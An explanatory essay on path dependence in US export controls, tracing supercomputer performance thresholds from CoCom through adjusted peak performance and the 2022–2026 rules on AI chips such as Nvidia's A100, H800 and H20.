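# Path dependence in export controls on AI chips and models

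## How export classification works and what path dependence means

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country and who may receive them. They cover weapons as well as dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) are dual-use items. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, and in 2026 it also began to restrict some AI models.

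Most of these controls start from a classification, the official decision on which entry of a control list, if any, an item falls under. Later rules on licenses, countries and cloud computing refer to that entry. A system that grows this way may show path dependence, a process in which an early choice makes later alternatives harder to adopt, so the choice persists beyond what its original reason would explain. A simpler possible explanation is that the original national security concern still holds. Choosing between the two explanations requires understanding both the licensing system and the theory of path dependence.

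### From classification to license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the dual-use export control system through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A US company that wants to sell AI chips to a data center abroad first determines whether the chips are subject to the EAR. If they are not, the company has no obligations under the EAR, according to BIS's *Part 734*. If they are, BIS's *Part 736* still allows the company to export them without a license unless the regulations require one.

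The company then classifies the chip by comparing its technical features with the entries on the control list, each of which has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The ECCN for advanced AI chips is 3A090. If the company is unsure, it can ask BIS, which has 14 calendar days to answer under *Part 750*, its rules on license applications.

Whether the company needs a license depends not only on the chip's classification number but also on where the chip is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS's *Part 742* covers destinations, using a chart that lists countries alongside reasons for control such as national security or regional stability. Requirements that depend on the user or the use begin at BIS's *§ 744.1 General provisions*, which covers, among other things, work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

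The same chip, under the same classification, can need a license because of its destination, its buyer or its use. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. An older requirement covers buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The November rule also requires a license when the exporter knows the chips will go to a data center that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies covered by the older requirement.

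The main control on users is the Entity List, which names organizations that the government considers a risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created it in 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation and later broadened it to other threats to national security and foreign policy, according to the bureau's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes the Treasury can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

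US export rules cover some transactions that a layperson would not expect them to. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the rules treat as an export to that person's country. An engineer in California may therefore need a license to share a chip design with a colleague on a work visa. Foreign direct product rules, described on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* page, extend US controls to goods that companies make abroad with US technology or equipment. These rules matter a great deal for AI chips because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones.

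If the sale needs a license, the company applies for one. BIS judges the application under a license review policy, which can range from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. A government can change this policy without changing the classification or the license requirement.

*Part 750* lays out the steps that follow:

- Within nine days, BIS checks the classification and then approves the application, announces that it intends to deny it, returns it, or refers it to other departments.
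- Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. One that wants a denial must cite legal grounds, and silence counts as no objection.
- If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides. A department that objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President.

The licensing process should take no more than 90 days, not counting time spent on certain checks on the buyer and consultations with other governments. Before a license is denied, the company has 20 days to respond, and it can appeal afterwards. Even after granting a license, BIS may revoke it without notice.

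Classification also has some influence over who reviews an application. The Defense Department mainly reviews items controlled for national security or regional stability, and the Energy Department mainly reviews those controlled for nuclear reasons. An official who chooses the reason for control therefore also influences which department reviews applications years later.

### Rules, letters and statutes

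BIS makes most controls by publishing a public rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the rule then binds everyone. This can happen quickly. The November 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published, with 60 days for comments afterwards. To undo a rule, BIS has to issue another one. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and never enforced it, but didn't remove the text from the regulations until November 2026.

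An is-informed letter works faster and in private. BIS writes to tell one company that certain transactions now need a license. The company must then stop even goods already in transit (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008). According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), this power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and BIS has used it fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Such letters often come before a broader public rule. Just Security thought the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models most likely rested on the same act.

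The act itself is a statute, so only Congress can amend it. It mostly delegates authority. Section 4814, *Administration of export controls*, directs the President to rely on the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and on the Director of National Intelligence. Congress can also write a classification directly into law, which no agency can then remove.

Two controls with the same security rationale could last for very different lengths of time just because of their legal form. BIS can withdraw a letter on its own, while repealing a statute takes a vote in both houses of Congress and normally the President's signature.

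### The theory of path dependence

The theory of path dependence comes from economists who studied competing technologies. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, traces it to a 1985 article by Paul David and to the idea that a small early advantage, or a few random shocks, could change the course of history. David's example was the QWERTY keyboard. Puffert, in an article also titled *Path Dependence*, recounts that typing schools happened to teach touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew the layout, and new typists learned it because offices had the machines. David gave three conditions for such an outcome: the parts of a system have to fit together, a technique has to become more worthwhile as more people use it, and investments in it have to be hard to undo.

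Arthur (1989) modeled the idea in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In Puffert's numerical version, half the buyers prefer technique A and half prefer B. A buyer's favorite is worth 10 at the start and the other technique 8, and each technique gains one point for every ten people who have adopted it. Buyers arrive in random order. At first they all choose their favorites, so the lead drifts back and forth. But once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, it is worth more even to buyers who initially preferred B, so nobody chooses B again. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes this as a random walk with absorbing barriers. An observer who knew everything about the buyers except their order of arrival could not predict the winner.

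The winner can also be the worse technique. Suppose that A starts at 10 points and gains one for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains three. Every buyer takes A because it is worth more at the time. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if buyers had chosen it instead.

The political scientist Paul Pierson applied the argument to government in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He uses "path dependence" only for processes in which each step makes a further step in the same direction more likely, not in the loose sense that means little more than that history matters. He illustrates such processes with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same color, and repeats.

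Suppose the first three draws are all red, which happens one time in four. The urn now holds four red balls and one black. The next draw will be red with probability 4/5, which is also red's average share in the long run. After three black draws, both figures would have been 1/5. Black still ends up in the majority in one out of 16 urns whose first three draws are red, but later draws change the shares less and less. The first draw moves red's share from 50 percent to either 67 or 33 percent, whereas in an urn of 1,000 balls no single draw can move it by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

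For export controls, each draw would be a new rule. When a rule borrows an existing definition, officials and exporters get more practice with that definition, which makes the next drafter more likely to borrow it too.

Pierson expects such processes to be common and hard to reverse in politics. Institutions take a lot of resources to set up, and people invest in skills and relationships that suit them. A badly designed agency rarely faces a competitor that could replace it. Politicians who change course face the drawbacks immediately, while the benefits tend to arrive after they leave office. Lawmakers may also deliberately make their rules hard to repeal to bind their successors. Governments can sometimes escape such a process by ordering everyone to switch at once, as Britain did when it adopted the metric system. Pierson thinks this works best when switching takes few resources and the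 main difficulty is coordination.

### The objection from efficiency

Old arrangements can survive for good reasons. A firm will keep an outdated machine as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one, and there is nothing irrational in that. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), build on this point and distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

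| Degree | What it means | What it would look like in export controls |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice has lasting effects but does no harm | BIS keeps an old chip threshold that works as well as any other |
| Second | The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known | Chip design changes in an unforeseeable way and the threshold catches the wrong products |
| Third | A better option was known and worth the cost of switching, and people still did not take it | BIS keeps the threshold although a workable replacement is available |

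Only third-degree path dependence involves an avoidable mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that it is common in markets, because anyone who sees the better option has a reason to try to bring it about.

Defenders of the theory answered that avoidable mistakes were never their main interest. Puffert points out that lock-in often occurs before anyone can know which option is better, and that it matters who wins and who loses even when the overall result is efficient. Pierson adds that nobody can take out a patent or raise venture capital to build a better political institution. The critics Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) acknowledge that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". Their objection is therefore weaker when applied to export controls than to keyboards, but it does mean that a control's age is not evidence of a mistake.

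### Telling path dependence from a common cause

If export controls are path dependent, new rules should reuse old definitions, reversal should become harder with time, and some controls should outlive their reason. But a lasting threat could produce much of the same record. Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, use the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's term "constant causes" for forces that keep an outcome stable by operating year after year. Rivalry with China is the obvious candidate. If each new administration would have restricted the same chips anyway, the first classification explains little. Faster chips are another candidate, because a fixed limit on chip speed covers more products every year without any new decision.

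A rule's wording is seldom enough to tell whether the rule comes from path dependence or from current policy reasons. The November 2026 rule is an example. BIS calls its new control on remote computing "a logical extension of existing controls", and the rule reuses the older test of where a company has its headquarters, which looks like path dependence. But BIS also gives a current reason, that rented computing power can train models for use in weapons and espionage.

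Better evidence comes from cases where the original reason for a control has weakened or disappeared. If a control stays in place after the threat recedes or foreign suppliers begin to sell the same product freely, a constant cause cannot explain it. Path dependence was weak or absent if the control is removed soon after such a change. There have been few such cases for AI chips so far, because the rivalry with China has continued throughout. Supercomputers, encryption and satellites have longer histories and provide more cases.

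Officials' reuse of a definition is evidence of path dependence only if the definition fits the new problem poorly and a better one was available. Otherwise, they may have kept it because it worked.

Testing whether a control becomes harder to reverse over time requires comparing early and late attempts to relax it, and looking for anything that made the later attempt harder, such as compliance systems, matching rules in allied countries, or firms that had come to profit from the restriction. The Diffusion Rule is a useful but ambiguous case. BIS abandoned it within four months of publication, before enforcing any of it, when the theory would expect reversal to be easy. But a new administration with a different view of the policy had also taken office, which could also explain the reversal.

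Path dependence also implies that similar items first classified differently would continue to be treated differently, whereas a constant cause should push them toward similar treatment.

Finally, Collier and Munck note that scholars disagree about how much time must pass before anyone can judge, and that even a high chance of survival at each step becomes a low one over many steps. If, for illustration, every control had a 90 percent chance of surviving a given year, it would have a 66 percent chance of lasting four years, so the survival of the 2022 chip controls into 2026 is weak evidence for either explanation. Only about 4 percent of controls would last thirty years.

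## Supercomputers: how fixed performance thresholds aged

Western governments controlled exports of fast computers for decades before they controlled AI chips, mostly by setting a speed above which an exporter needed a license. Fast computers help engineers design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft, so speed was a reasonable sign of military value. But ordinary computers became faster every year, so a limit that at first covered only a few machines could soon cover office computers.

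### CoCom and the first speed limits

The United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep sensitive technology from the Soviet Union and its satellite states. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), its members kept a common list of controlled goods and could block one another's exports. To slow the spread of weapons, the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales to countries outside the communist bloc. CoCom dissolved in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to control. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, keeps shared lists but leaves licensing decisions to each government.

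In the 1980s US officials measured computer speed by the "processing data rate", roughly the number of bits a processor could handle per second. Experts disagreed about how to apply it to machines with several processors. Lawrence (1989), in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, gives an example based on earlier limits for China. A company could have exported a machine with sixteen linked processors, each with its own memory, because officials rated each processor separately, at 88 million bits per second. It could not have exported a weaker machine with only two of those processors sharing one larger memory. For shared memory, officials added 75 percent of the second processor's rate to the first's, which made 154 million, and the machine then had too much memory for its speed.

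### Composite theoretical performance

In 1991 the Commerce Department began to use a new measure, composite theoretical performance (CTP), counted in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US control list, sets out the calculation:

1. Find the effective rate R of each computing element, the part of a processor that does arithmetic. For floating-point arithmetic, which most scientific programs use, R is the number of additions or multiplications per microsecond, whichever is higher.
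2. Adjust R for word length (WL), the number of bits in each number that the element works on. The adjustment is L = 1/3 + WL/96, and the element's theoretical performance is TP = R × L.
3. Add up the elements, starting with the fastest: CTP = TP₁ + C₂TP₂ + … + CₙTPₙ. If the elements share memory, each C is 0.75.

L equals 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers, so an operation on longer numbers counts for more. If an element can work with several word lengths, the exporter must use the one that gives the highest score. For elements that do not share memory, C falls from 0.75 to 0.30 as their number grows, and slow connections can reduce it further. Exporters do not add together the performance of computers on an ordinary local network.

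The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) describes a server with four AMD Opteron processors that share memory and run at 2.6 gigahertz, or 2,600 million cycles per second. Each processor completes one 64-bit addition and one 64-bit multiplication per cycle, which count as two computing elements. Each element therefore has R = 2,600, L = 1 and TP = 2,600. The server has eight elements, so its CTP is 2,600 + 7 × 0.75 × 2,600 = 16,250 MTOPS.

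That figure is a minimum because it leaves out operations on shorter words. If an element can do two 32-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation, R doubles while L falls only to 2/3, so the score rises by a third. A thousand of these servers on an ordinary network would still count as one server.

### How the threshold rose

McLoughlin and Fergusson trace the thresholds up to 2002. From 1996, the main thresholds applied to "tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Japan and most of Western Europe were in tier 1 and needed no license, while Iran, Libya and other countries in tier 4 could buy almost nothing.

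| Date | Speed above which exporters needed a license |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in tier 3, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
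| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit |

Between 1992 and 2002 the threshold rose almost a thousandfold, doubling about once a year. No particular number was locked in, though allies sometimes slowed a change. When the United States raised the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS under its agreement with Japan in 1993, Japan protested and raised its own only to 1,500.

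The end of the Cold War partly tests path dependence, because the supercomputer controls outlasted the adversary CoCom was created to counter. But governments relaxed the controls considerably, and they already had another reason to keep some, which was the spread of nuclear weapons. That constant concern can explain much of the controls' survival without path dependence.

Officials mostly chose new thresholds based on what the industry was about to sell. According to *Export Controls* (2000), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, manufacturers expected an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so the administration set the tier 3 threshold slightly higher, at 28,000. The forecasts could be wrong. The threshold was raised in January 2002 because officials expected servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips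 to become widespread, but GAO found that only one of ten companies it surveyed had such a machine, IT World Canada reported.

### The notice requirement of 1998

Congress made one part of the system harder to change. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* recounts that in 1997 companies exported several fast computers without licenses to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China. Under the 1996 rules, exporters were responsible for determining whether a buyer was military.

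Congress responded in November 1997 with the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998. The act required companies to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If another department objected within ten days, the sale needed a license. The act also required checks on the computers after delivery. The President could raise the threshold, but the new level could not take effect until six months after a report to Congress.

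Ordinary chips soon passed the original level. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected a 6,100-MTOPS processor that fall. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. President Clinton raised the notice level to 6,500, then 12,500, then 28,000, but each increase took effect half a year late. In August 2000 the license threshold for tier 3 rose to 28,000 MTOPS immediately, but companies still had to give notice of anything above 12,500 until the following February.

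The act also kept the wider system in place after President Clinton no longer supported it. In January 2001, he said he favored ending export controls on high-performance computers because no meaningful standard for them existed. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that he kept the controls because the act required it, but recommended that the next administration seek repeal. The House rejected repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

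The rule's survival is the strongest evidence of path dependence in the history of computer controls, because the official in charge of it wanted it gone. The evidence is not conclusive, because the House had a chance to repeal the rule and a majority preferred to keep it. Some members may have thought that the danger remained. Congress also wrote controls on satellites into statute.

### Clusters and foreign suppliers

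The more basic problem, which frequent threshold increases could not solve, was that buyers could link many permitted computers into a powerful cluster. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) had already warned the government that US-made computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were beyond effective control worldwide and that those of 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. The 1996 threshold for civilian buyers followed their forecast.

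A second study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), sets out three conditions that must hold for controls to be effective: some important security problems require high-performance computers, countries of concern have the scientific and military skills to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make control possible.

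GAO found in 2000 that the third condition no longer held for much of the market. Clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new tier 3 threshold. One research center in India, a tier 3 country, had a cluster. Linking computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, and much of the software was free. GAO called the system "ineffective". It noted that raising the threshold to match the clusters would not fix the flaws in MTOPS as a measure, because MTOPS depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out factors such as memory access and internal connections.

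The second condition remained largely untested. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer had asked the US government which countries could use fast computers productively for which military purposes, and received few answers. They identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The President's August 2000 report to Congress was supposed to cover all of them but discussed 22.

Defenders of the controls could point out that the government revised them five times between 1993 and August 2000, so exporters rarely faced an outdated threshold for long. Supporters of MTOPS argued that an imperfect common measure was better than none. Clusters performed at best about a third as well as the leading purpose-built parallel computers, and officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one. Some problems also cannot be divided into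 parts that separate machines can solve at the same time. A control on the most specialized supercomputers, of which the industry sold perhaps 300 a year, could still work.

On this view, the thresholds delayed access to new computers. A laboratory in a tier 3 country could not freely buy a new type of computer until it was close to mass production, and by then the United States had faster machines. There is some evidence that the delay mattered. After the United States had refused several licenses, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory reportedly evaded the rules to get 16 IBM computers, which suggests that it did not consider homemade clusters a full substitute. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move the machines to a civilian center. The claim is plausible but not established, because nobody measured how much time the controls gained or whether they slowed any weapons program.

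### From MTOPS to adjusted peak performance

By 2000 government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was out of date, yet it stayed in use until April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains the change. CTP rated cheap, widely sold processors about the same as vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole series of numbers and mattered more for national security. Counting operations on short words, a standard feature of multimedia chips, could also overstate a machine's scientific performance by up to a factor of two.

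The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), is simpler. An exporter takes each processor's peak speed in trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations per second, multiplies it by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other, and adds the results to get a total in weighted teraflops.

The four-processor Opteron server scores 4 × 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00624 weighted teraflops, which is 0.8 percent of the new license threshold. Under the old measure, it was at 8.6 percent or more of the threshold. A 16-processor Cray X1E, a vector machine, scores 0.26, about 35 percent of the new threshold. The change therefore relaxed controls on ordinary computers much more than on specialized ones. One reason BIS gave for the new threshold was that Chinese clusters of ordinary computers already ranked among the world's 500 fastest. It expected license applications to fall by about 90 percent, a reduction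 of only six applications over six months.

The delay before 2006 may have been an avoidable mistake, the kind that Liebowitz and Margolis call third-degree path dependence. That depends on whether a workable alternative existed earlier. A Commerce advisory committee had considered three alternatives by 2000: counting processors, measuring power use and running a standard benchmark program. Experts could not agree on what a processor was, power use did not track performance, and benchmark results changed with the operating system. Keeping MTOPS for a while was therefore defensible.

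APP, however, drew on existing industry standards, and the switch was quick once the U.S. government wanted it. The Defense and Energy departments assessed the options in 2004, the United States proposed the new threshold in April 2005, and all 40 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had accepted it by December. An earlier start would probably have produced a replacement sooner, though nobody has shown this.

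Export controls on computers kept using a speed number each time the formula changed, and since 2022 US rules for AI chips have used another, total processing performance. Little path dependence is needed to explain this continuity. A licensing officer needs a single figure that an exporter can calculate without running software and that the government can audit. BIS lists these requirements in its guide, and few of the alternatives that experts proposed in 2000 met them.

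Some details of the formulas suggest path dependence more strongly. The 75 percent credit for additional processors with shared memory carried over from the processing data rate to CTP, and the exclusion of ordinary networks carried over from CTP to APP, although GAO had by then identified clusters as the main weakness of the controls. BIS said it kept or adapted many of the old notes so that exporters could follow familiar rules, which is the sort of learning effect Pierson describes. But excluding ordinary networks may also have been sensible, because a government that cannot control ordinary parts gains little by counting their combined performance.

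Old thresholds also survived in less prominent parts of the rules. The threshold for anti-terrorism controls was 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s. In 2006 BIS converted it to the new unit without meaningfully raising it. Another provision exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less from a requirement to notify Congress. Officials "repeatedly overlooked" this limit, in BIS's words, when they raised the main threshold. Eventually every computer controlled for national security was too fast to qualify for the exemption. The thresholds that affected large sales changed most often, probably because manufacturers had a reason to ask for increases.

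## How the 2022 chip definition set the terms of later rules

The first US limit on AI chips was defined by comparison with a single product. On August 26, 2022, BIS told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that its A100 chip and forthcoming H100 needed a license for China and Russia. The order took effect immediately and also covered computers containing either chip, according to a company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* (2022). McGregor (2022) reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* that Nvidia could lose up to $400 million in sales. Its competitor AMD received a similar order.

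The letter also required a license for any future Nvidia chip that matched or exceeded the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips, according to ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China*. Six weeks later BIS turned this comparison into numerical thresholds.

### The A100 as the yardstick

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released on October 7, created ECCN 3A090. A chip fell under the new entry if it met two conditions at once:

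- Its connections to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting both directions but leaving out traffic to and from working memory.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to at least 4,800.

The 2022 definition combined processing speed with connection speed because developers train a large model on many chips that constantly exchange partial results. A fast chip with slow connections therefore spends some of its time waiting for data.

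Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones. Both figures give a score of 4,992, 4 percent above the threshold. Its direct links to other chips carry exactly 600 GB/s. BIS evidently set the limits to cover the A100 and anything better.

Chips covered by the new entry needed a license for export to China, and BIS would usually refuse one. The agency said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It also asked the public whether "a broader or different scope of control" would be better, which suggests officials regarded the first definition as provisional.

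The entry covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by reducing a chip's performance on either one. The company kept the A100's processing speed, cut its links to 400 GB/s and sold it in China as the A800. It then made the same cut to the H100, whose links normally carry 900 GB/s, to make the H800. Both chips stayed below 600 GB/s even counting their ordinary computer connections, which add 64 GB/s to the A800's total and 128 GB/s to the H800's. The H800 had more than three times the processing speed that the entry allowed for a chip with fast links, and it needed no license under 3A090.

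### The 2023 revision

BIS concluded within a year that chips outside the entry "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in effect from November 17, 2023, dropped the connection test from 3A090 and replaced it with two measures:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres**

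MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The industry counts that as two operations, which is why the formula contains a 2. The exporter calculates TPP for each processing unit and adds the results, leaving out any speed gained by skipping zeros. If the chip supports several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP. The applicable die area covers only processing dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern chips.

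The 2023 wording fixed mistakes in the 2022 definition. Companies had complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning. The 2022 text also took the bit length from the longest input or output, but AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the running total in 32 bits. Read literally, the text would have given the A100 a score of 312 × 32 = 9,984 instead of 312 × 16 = 4,992. The 2023 formula uses only the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication.

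The revised entry has two tiers. A data center chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter one, if it has either:

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

It falls under 3A090.b if it has either:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

BIS added density to stop buyers from combining many small chips. For example, three chips that each have a TPP of 1,700 and a die of 280 square millimetres would have a combined TPP of 5,100, more than an A100. Each chip would be far below the 4,800 threshold, but its density of 6.07 would put it in the stricter tier.

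The number 5.92 may come from the 2022 threshold of 4,800. It is the density of a chip with that TPP and a die of about 811 square millimetres, close to the size of Nvidia's largest dies at the time. If BIS calculated it that way, the 2022 definition also shaped a test meant to fix it.

Chips not designed or marketed for data centers stay outside 3A090 if their TPP is below 4,800, but the strongest gaming chips exceed that. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) notes that the controls reached flagship consumer products as well as data center ones.

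### Five chips under two tests

The table shows the results of both tests for the A100, the three chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and the H200, a later version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The speeds are for the versions with direct links and are Nvidia's published figures, except for the H20, whose speeds are reported figures. The A100 and A800 dies measure 826 square millimetres, and the others measure 814.

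| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Direct links (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Covered | Covered, 3A090.a |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Not covered | Covered, 3A090.a |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | Not covered | Covered, 3A090.a |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Not covered | Not covered |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Covered | Covered, 3A090.a |

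The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 (296 × 8), 1.3 percent below the 2,400 limit. Because its TPP is above 1,600, its performance density also had to stay below 3.2. A chip with the same TPP on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have failed that test. Nvidia met both limits by using a full-size die and disabling much of its processing capacity.

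The H20's chip-to-chip links are more than twice as fast as the H800's. The 2023 test ignored link speed, so Nvidia had no reason to keep limiting it. In that respect, correcting the 2022 definition improved the next chip Nvidia made for China.

### What a speed test misses

TPP measures how fast a chip calculates, but in some uses the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from its memory. This is common in inference, which means running a trained model. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory.

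A chip serving one user with a model of 70 billion one-byte weights must read all 70 gigabytes from memory for each token. The H20's memory delivers about 4,000 GB/s, so this takes 17.5 milliseconds. The calculation needs about two operations per weight and takes less than half a millisecond. An H100 calculates almost seven times as fast, but its memory delivers only 3,350 GB/s, so each token takes about 21 milliseconds. In this case, the H20 is faster than the H100, even though only the H100 falls under 3A090.

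The result changes when many people use the model at once. The chip can read the weights once for all of them, but it has to do more calculation for each additional user. On the H20, calculation takes as long as reading the weights at about 37 users, and adding more users doesn't raise total output. The H100 reaches that point at about 295 users, when it produces nearly seven times as many tokens per second as the H20. This simple estimate leaves out the memory each conversation occupies, so memory matters more in practice.

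TPP is therefore a fair guide to training, which does many calculations each time the weights are read, but a poor guide to some kinds of inference. The gap between processing speed and memory bandwidth will probably widen. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that 16-bit processing speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double.

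BIS first brought memory into 3A090 in December 2024, in an interim rule described in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024). The rule added paragraph 3A090.c, which covers high-bandwidth memory: memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed next to a processor. The paragraph applies if the stack's bandwidth in GB/s divided by its area in square millimetres is above 2. A stack of 100 square millimetres would therefore be covered if it delivered more than 200 GB/s.

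In *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs saw the memory control as a way to prevent loopholes. The control made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips with imported memory. But it did not apply to memory already mounted in a finished processor, so the H20 was unaffected. BIS dealt with the H20 in April 2025 through another is-informed letter.

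The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, added a memory limit for finished chips. The rule made exports to China eligible for case-by-case review if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS again seems to have set the limits to fit particular products. It named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and by AMD's published figures the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900. Applicants must also report the speed of the chip's connections, which BIS had removed from the classification test in 2023.

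### Is TPP a descendant of the supercomputer measures?

TPP resembles composite theoretical performance (CTP), the supercomputer performance measure that BIS abandoned in 2006. Both adjust a theoretical peak speed for the length of the numbers processed and use whichever length gives the highest score.

TPP's adjustment, though, doesn't inflate scores for operations on short numbers as CTP's did. Under CTP, an 8-bit operation counted for 5/12 of a 64-bit one, and under TPP it counts for 1/8. The A100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so switching to 8 bits would raise its score by two thirds with CTP's weights but leaves its TPP unchanged.

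Adjusted peak performance (APP), the measure that replaced CTP, differs even more. It counts only 64-bit operations, which matter in scientific simulation but little in AI. A single A100 scores at most about 18 weighted teraflops, well below the limit of 29 that applied to computers in 2022, so reusing that measure and limit would not have covered it.

APP stayed in force for computers alongside the new measure. When a company asked which applied, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered in 2023 that 3A090 is based on the performance of a single chip, while APP adds up the performance of several. A computer could exceed both limits, so BIS added a paragraph to the older entry to cover computers that also met the new thresholds.

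Officials did borrow from the older system in other ways. When a company objected that one controlled chip could bring a whole computer under control, BIS replied that "this structure is not new", since exporters already had to rate a computer's processors to calculate its APP. BIS also considered writing a practitioner's guide for the chip formula, as it had for APP, but decided to simplify the formula instead.

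They were not bound by that system, however. One commenter cited a 1951 CoCom principle as a reason to remove the phrase "specially designed" from the new entries. BIS kept the phrase and pointed out that CoCom no longer existed.

This suggests that TPP resembles the older measures mainly because officials had the same practical needs. The procedures around it carried over more than the formula did.

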